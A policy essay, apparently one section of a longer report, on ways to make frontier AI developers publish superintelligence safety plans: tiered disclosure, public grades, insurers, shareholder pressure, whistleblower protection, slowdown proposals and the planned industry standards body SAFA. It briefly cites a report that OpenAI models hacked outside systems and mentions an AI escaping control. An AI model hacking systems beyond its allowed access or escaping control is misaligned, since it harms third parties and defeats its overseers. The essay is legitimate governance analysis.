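A company may be willing to show a regulator information that it would never show its rivals. Participants in the workshop favored tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. For a superintelligence safety plan, the public version could contain the halting rule and the names of the people who can apply it, and the confidential version could contain security measures and unpublished research. Tiered disclosure would suit Safe Superintelligence better than a safe harbor would, because the company seems to be guarding its ideas.

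Since the financial crisis of 2008, large banks in the United States have had to file a similar kind of plan, called a "living will", that explains how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. Each has a short public section and a much longer confidential one. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Four fixed the problems by the deadline. Regulators restricted the expansion of the fifth, Wells Fargo, until it fixed its plan too.

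The bank regulators could reject a bad plan and punish a bank that didn't improve it. Similar power over AI companies would matter most where leaders doubt the danger, since they could otherwise file a plan with almost nothing in it. No US agency has comparable power over AI developers. Plans can also go unused, as when Credit Suisse failed in 2023 and the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of carrying out the resolution plan they had prepared.

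Who receives the information also matters. Jackson and colleagues report that participants wanted a trusted third party outside both government and industry, and cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. The US aviation regulator first collected pilots' reports itself, but many pilots distrusted it, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports. However, pilots report small mistakes that many others have also made, whereas a regulator would know at once which company had written a superintelligence safety plan, even with the company's name removed.

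### Public grades

If an independent group grades companies and gives every silent one an F, people who would have ignored the silence may start to read it as bad news. In the table above, that change could reduce silence as much as the safe harbor does. At a cost of 10, making an audience that ignores silence skeptical of it would cut the silent share from 60% to 20%.

The best evidence from AI is Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit information that was not yet public. By late 2025 it had fallen to about 40. Stanford had changed which companies it scored and the criteria it used, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the early gains do not seem to have lasted.

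Evidence from restaurants is disputed too. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2019 and attributed the apparent fall to an unrelated salmonella outbreak.

FLI's grades have not yet led any developer to publish a full plan. A company can ignore an F if its customers and investors ignore it too. Grades also tend to reward longer documents, because an outside panel can count pages more easily than it can judge whether a monitoring method would work.

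### Insurers, customers and shareholders

Investors may dislike a plan because they see only its costs. An insurer could change that by charging less to a developer with a good plan, so the plan would save the developer money. The developer could also show the plan to the insurer privately.

Trout and colleagues give two precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new dangers of electricity, and it wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Later, the Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims against anesthesiologists and used them to work out which practices prevented deaths. The US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that deaths from anesthesia had fallen from about two in 10,000 in the early 1980s to one in 200,000 or fewer. Better monitoring equipment was a large part of the reason, so the decline can't all be credited to insurers.

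Insurance is least likely to help with loss of control, because the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay. Some insurers already exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes loss of control has no reason to ask how a developer would prevent it. Insurers may also be asking too little about the risks they do cover. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's of London think their policyholders manage AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reports having mature governance for autonomous agents.

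For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest special institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer for developers of frontier models. If ten developers shared losses equally, a $100 billion accident at one would cost each of them $10 billion, so they would all have a reason to read each other's plans. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which every operator has to contribute if an accident costs more than one plant's insurance covers. Trout's company sells AI insurance, so it would benefit if developers took this advice.

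Large customers can have a similar influence if they act together. After a building collapse in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people in 2013, most of them garment workers, over 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement to stop buying from factories that refused independent safety inspections or repairs. Inspectors published reports on about 1,600 factories, and within five years the owners had fixed roughly 90% of the hazards in the first round of reports. AI customers are in a weaker position because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A customer that stopped buying from all three because they lacked safety plans would have few good alternatives. Most customers also worry more about whether the model works than about whether its successors might harm other people.

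Shareholders can vote on proposals that ask a company to publish something. In 2017, 62% of votes at ExxonMobil supported a request for a report on how climate policy would affect its business, up from 38% a year earlier. Exxon published the report the following February, but it was not very candid and concluded that the company faced little risk.

Shareholder proposals about AI have received some support, including about 37% of votes at Apple in 2024 for one asking the company to report on its use of AI. But founders hold so many of the votes at Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic that a proposal there can hardly pass without their support, though it can still embarrass them.

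### Protecting staff who report broken promises

A promise is more believable if someone inside the company can safely report that it has been broken. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some employees knew about a problem that regulators and the public learned about only after the damage.

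Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. That suggests rewards matter, not just protection from being fired, although health care differs from other industries in many ways.

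AI companies have changed their practices under this kind of pressure. Departing OpenAI staff used to risk losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped this policy in May 2024, after the press published the terms. California's new law protects only some staff.

Better whistleblower protection would address vague or broken commitments but not the lack of a plan, because employees cannot report a company for breaking a halting rule it never wrote. The reform could also backfire, since a company that expects its staff to report broken promises has another reason to make fewer promises.

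Job candidates also have influence. In his November essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own strategy, and gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, a researcher would lose little by telling an employer that she turned it down because it had no plan.

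### Why nobody wants to go first

All of these remedies leave each company worrying about its rivals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by themselves. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone at once.

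The problem is easy to see with two developers deciding whether to promise a firm halting rule. Each promise makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth $10 billion to each of them. But a company that promises alone also loses $15 billion of business to the other. The possible results, in billions, are:

| | Rival promises | Rival does not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company promises | +20 | −5 |
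| Company does not promise | +25 | 0 |

The company gains $5 billion by not promising, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither promises, although both would be $20 billion better off if both promised.

An offer to slow down if others do is therefore only a start, because after both companies agree, either can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Each needs a way to check that the other is complying. The figures are invented, and a company that valued its own safety more highly might promise to slow down even if the other did not.

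### The slowdown proposals

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's to check whether it follows its safety practices and commitments. The evaluators would also report incidents and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

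In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

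Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The proposals to slow down still depend on companies working together and, to some extent, on regulation, according to the story.

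Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to slowing AI development than to publishing safety plans. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, even if they mean well. An agreement that each company will publish a safety plan, and decide for itself what to include, should be much easier to defend.

Neither proposal would require such a plan. Evaluators can check a company only against the commitments it has made, so they would have little to check on superintelligence at a company that has made no commitments about it. In November, Amodei named five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of these is a plan, though a risk assessment could contain some of the same information. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that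 AI could not be built safely, but the company has not published a test for deciding this.

### The standards body and other agreements

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

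Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first tried to build a framework with the government. According to The Information's account, relayed by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

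SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The last of these comes closest to requiring a plan, because SAFA could decide that a promise to manage severe risks has to include a halting rule, though there are no reports so far that it will. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so the companies that join may still worry about rivals outside it.

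Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the September 29 White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a stake in the answer, but the question is fair, since under the plans for SAFA, a body founded by the audited companies would accredit the auditors.

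Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and does not require anyone to publish a superintelligence safety plan.

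A joint promise to publish can work, though. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and four more joined later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. Nine of the other 17 companies had published one by late 2025, though some of them might have done so anyway. The rest faced no penalty. Unlike the Paris Call, the commitments named a specific document and a deadline. Governments and companies could use the same approach for superintelligence safety plans.

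### Whether industry bodies protect their members

The main objection to bodies like SAFA is that they may protect their members from outside scrutiny. Lawmakers may see less need for a regulator if the industry seems to be regulating itself. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution. Others fear that SAFA will keep smaller competitors out.

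*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the model for their authority, SAFA. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC oversees it. SAFA would start with neither mandatory membership nor a regulator overseeing it. The SEC's oversight has mattered. In 1996 it censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers who had kept trading costs high, and made the organization spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

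The chemical industry set up a voluntary program called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, with mixed results. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. But Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. Members may have tried harder to prevent accidents because a large one damages every company's reputation. An escaped AI might similarly damage the reputation of every AI developer.

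The nuclear industry's own safety body has a better record but is much more secretive. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit plants and report to the operators' chief executives. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, although the government had also tightened its rules. A campaign group spent years seeking the institute's safety reports from the federal regulator, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them. SAFA could likewise collect a safety plan from every member without publishing any of them.
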